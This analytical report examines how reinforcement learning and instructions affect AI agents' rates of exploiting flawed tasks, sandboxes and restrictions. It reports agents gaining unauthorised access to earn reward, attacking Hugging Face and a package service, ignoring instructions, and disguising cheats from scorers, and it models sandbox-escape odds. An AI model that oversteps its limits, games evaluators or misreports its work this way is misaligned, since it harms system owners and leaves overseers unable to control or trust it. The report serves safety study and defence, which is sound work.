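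This comparison still does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because all of the later training differed. R1-Zero may have learned to use exploits from rewards, or V3 may have learned to avoid them from examples of good behaviour. The two models may also differ in ability. Reinforcement learning also does not always lead to a high exploit rate. Thaman describes it as part of the training of the Claude 4.5 models, which used no exploits on the standard tasks.

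Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after comparison by testing four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, mainly with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 56% above V3's, whereas in Thaman's tests R1-Zero's rate was 23 times V3's. R1 and R1-Zero are different models and the tasks differ, so neither figure is a general measure of what such training does.

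The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The difference fits the models' training, which included many coding problems. Some of the increase probably reflects greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had learned specific exploits that earned reward in training or more general habits of reasoning that lead to exploits.

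OpenAI's records include exploits that did earn reward. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the evaluator rewarded the copy. Another had to give a social-media post a particular time, although the site offered no way to set one. It obtained access it was not meant to have, changed the time and earned the reward.

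OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run for the model behind most of the July attack. Probing was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. We would expect this trend if reward had reinforced the behaviour. But the model was also changing in other ways during the run, and OpenAI describes no comparison run in which probing was not rewarded.

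In both of OpenAI's examples, the agent met a restriction, got past it and earned a reward. Training in a sandbox with flawed restrictions can therefore teach an agent to look for ways around them. If the restrictions had held, neither exploit would have earned anything. Repairing the task also helps, since the second agent would not have needed to look for further access if it had had a working way to set the time.

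### What instructions achieved in the OpenAI incident

OpenAI found that using the setup of a public product, instead of the short, generic prompts it uses to test research models, could cut attacks on its infrastructure more than 100-fold. This suggests that the same model can behave very differently in another setting. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its report refers to the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, its coding agent, in another. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the surrounding software together. That software can limit which tools an agent has and how it uses them, so part of the reduction may have come from restrictions rather than the instructions.

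Wijk and colleagues report that the agents in July were also told clearly that only one method of attack was permitted and that any other would fail. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many tried to make a cheat look legitimate to the scorer, so the warning affected how they cheated more than whether they cheated.

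Some agents stopped even though nothing blocked them. One had access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked the other agents, and dropped the idea after one objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). Its restraint was narrow, however, because it was working from a computer that agents had already broken into.

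Agents also reacted in different ways when Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. One decided to wait, and another posted on the message board that its login details no longer worked. That same day, agents attacked OpenAI's package service again and gained administrator control of it. Activity on the board fell sharply, but a large share of the agents had stopped running the day before, so the drop is poor evidence that the block made agents give up.

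### Tendencies and guarantees

Instructions and training only make exploits less likely. GPT-5 still exploited 9% of the conflicting tasks when it had an exit, and o3 exploited 33% under the strictest prompt. Even after training to prefer ordinary tools, Qwen3-8B turned to more powerful ones too early in 27% of scenarios. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a company that runs a million tasks would have 1,000 exploits. A working restriction is certain to block the exploit it targets, which matters most when a single failure could do serious harm.

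Restrictions failed where the incentive to cheat stayed strong. OpenAI's rebuilt package service kept agents off the internet for only about two days, and OpenAI now advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust. An agent less inclined to cheat should use fewer exploits of every kind, including those nobody has thought to restrict.

The July incident supports this reply only in part. It shows that restrictions can fail under sustained pressure, but the agents also disregarded their instructions, so it is no reason to rely on instructions instead. Restrictions and instructions are more useful together, because an imperfect restriction is more likely to hold when instructions reduce the number of attempts to get around it.

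Suppose a sandbox has a flaw that one search in 1,000 would find, and 3,000 agents search for a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the developer makes the flaw ten times harder to find, the chance falls to about 26%. If the developer instead gives agents better instructions and a permitted way to stop, so that only 30 search, the chance falls to about 3%.

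These figures depend on the searches being independent and on the 30 remaining agents being no better at searching than the other 2,970. The agents that keep looking despite an exit and clear instructions may be the most persistent, which would make the true chance higher than 3%.
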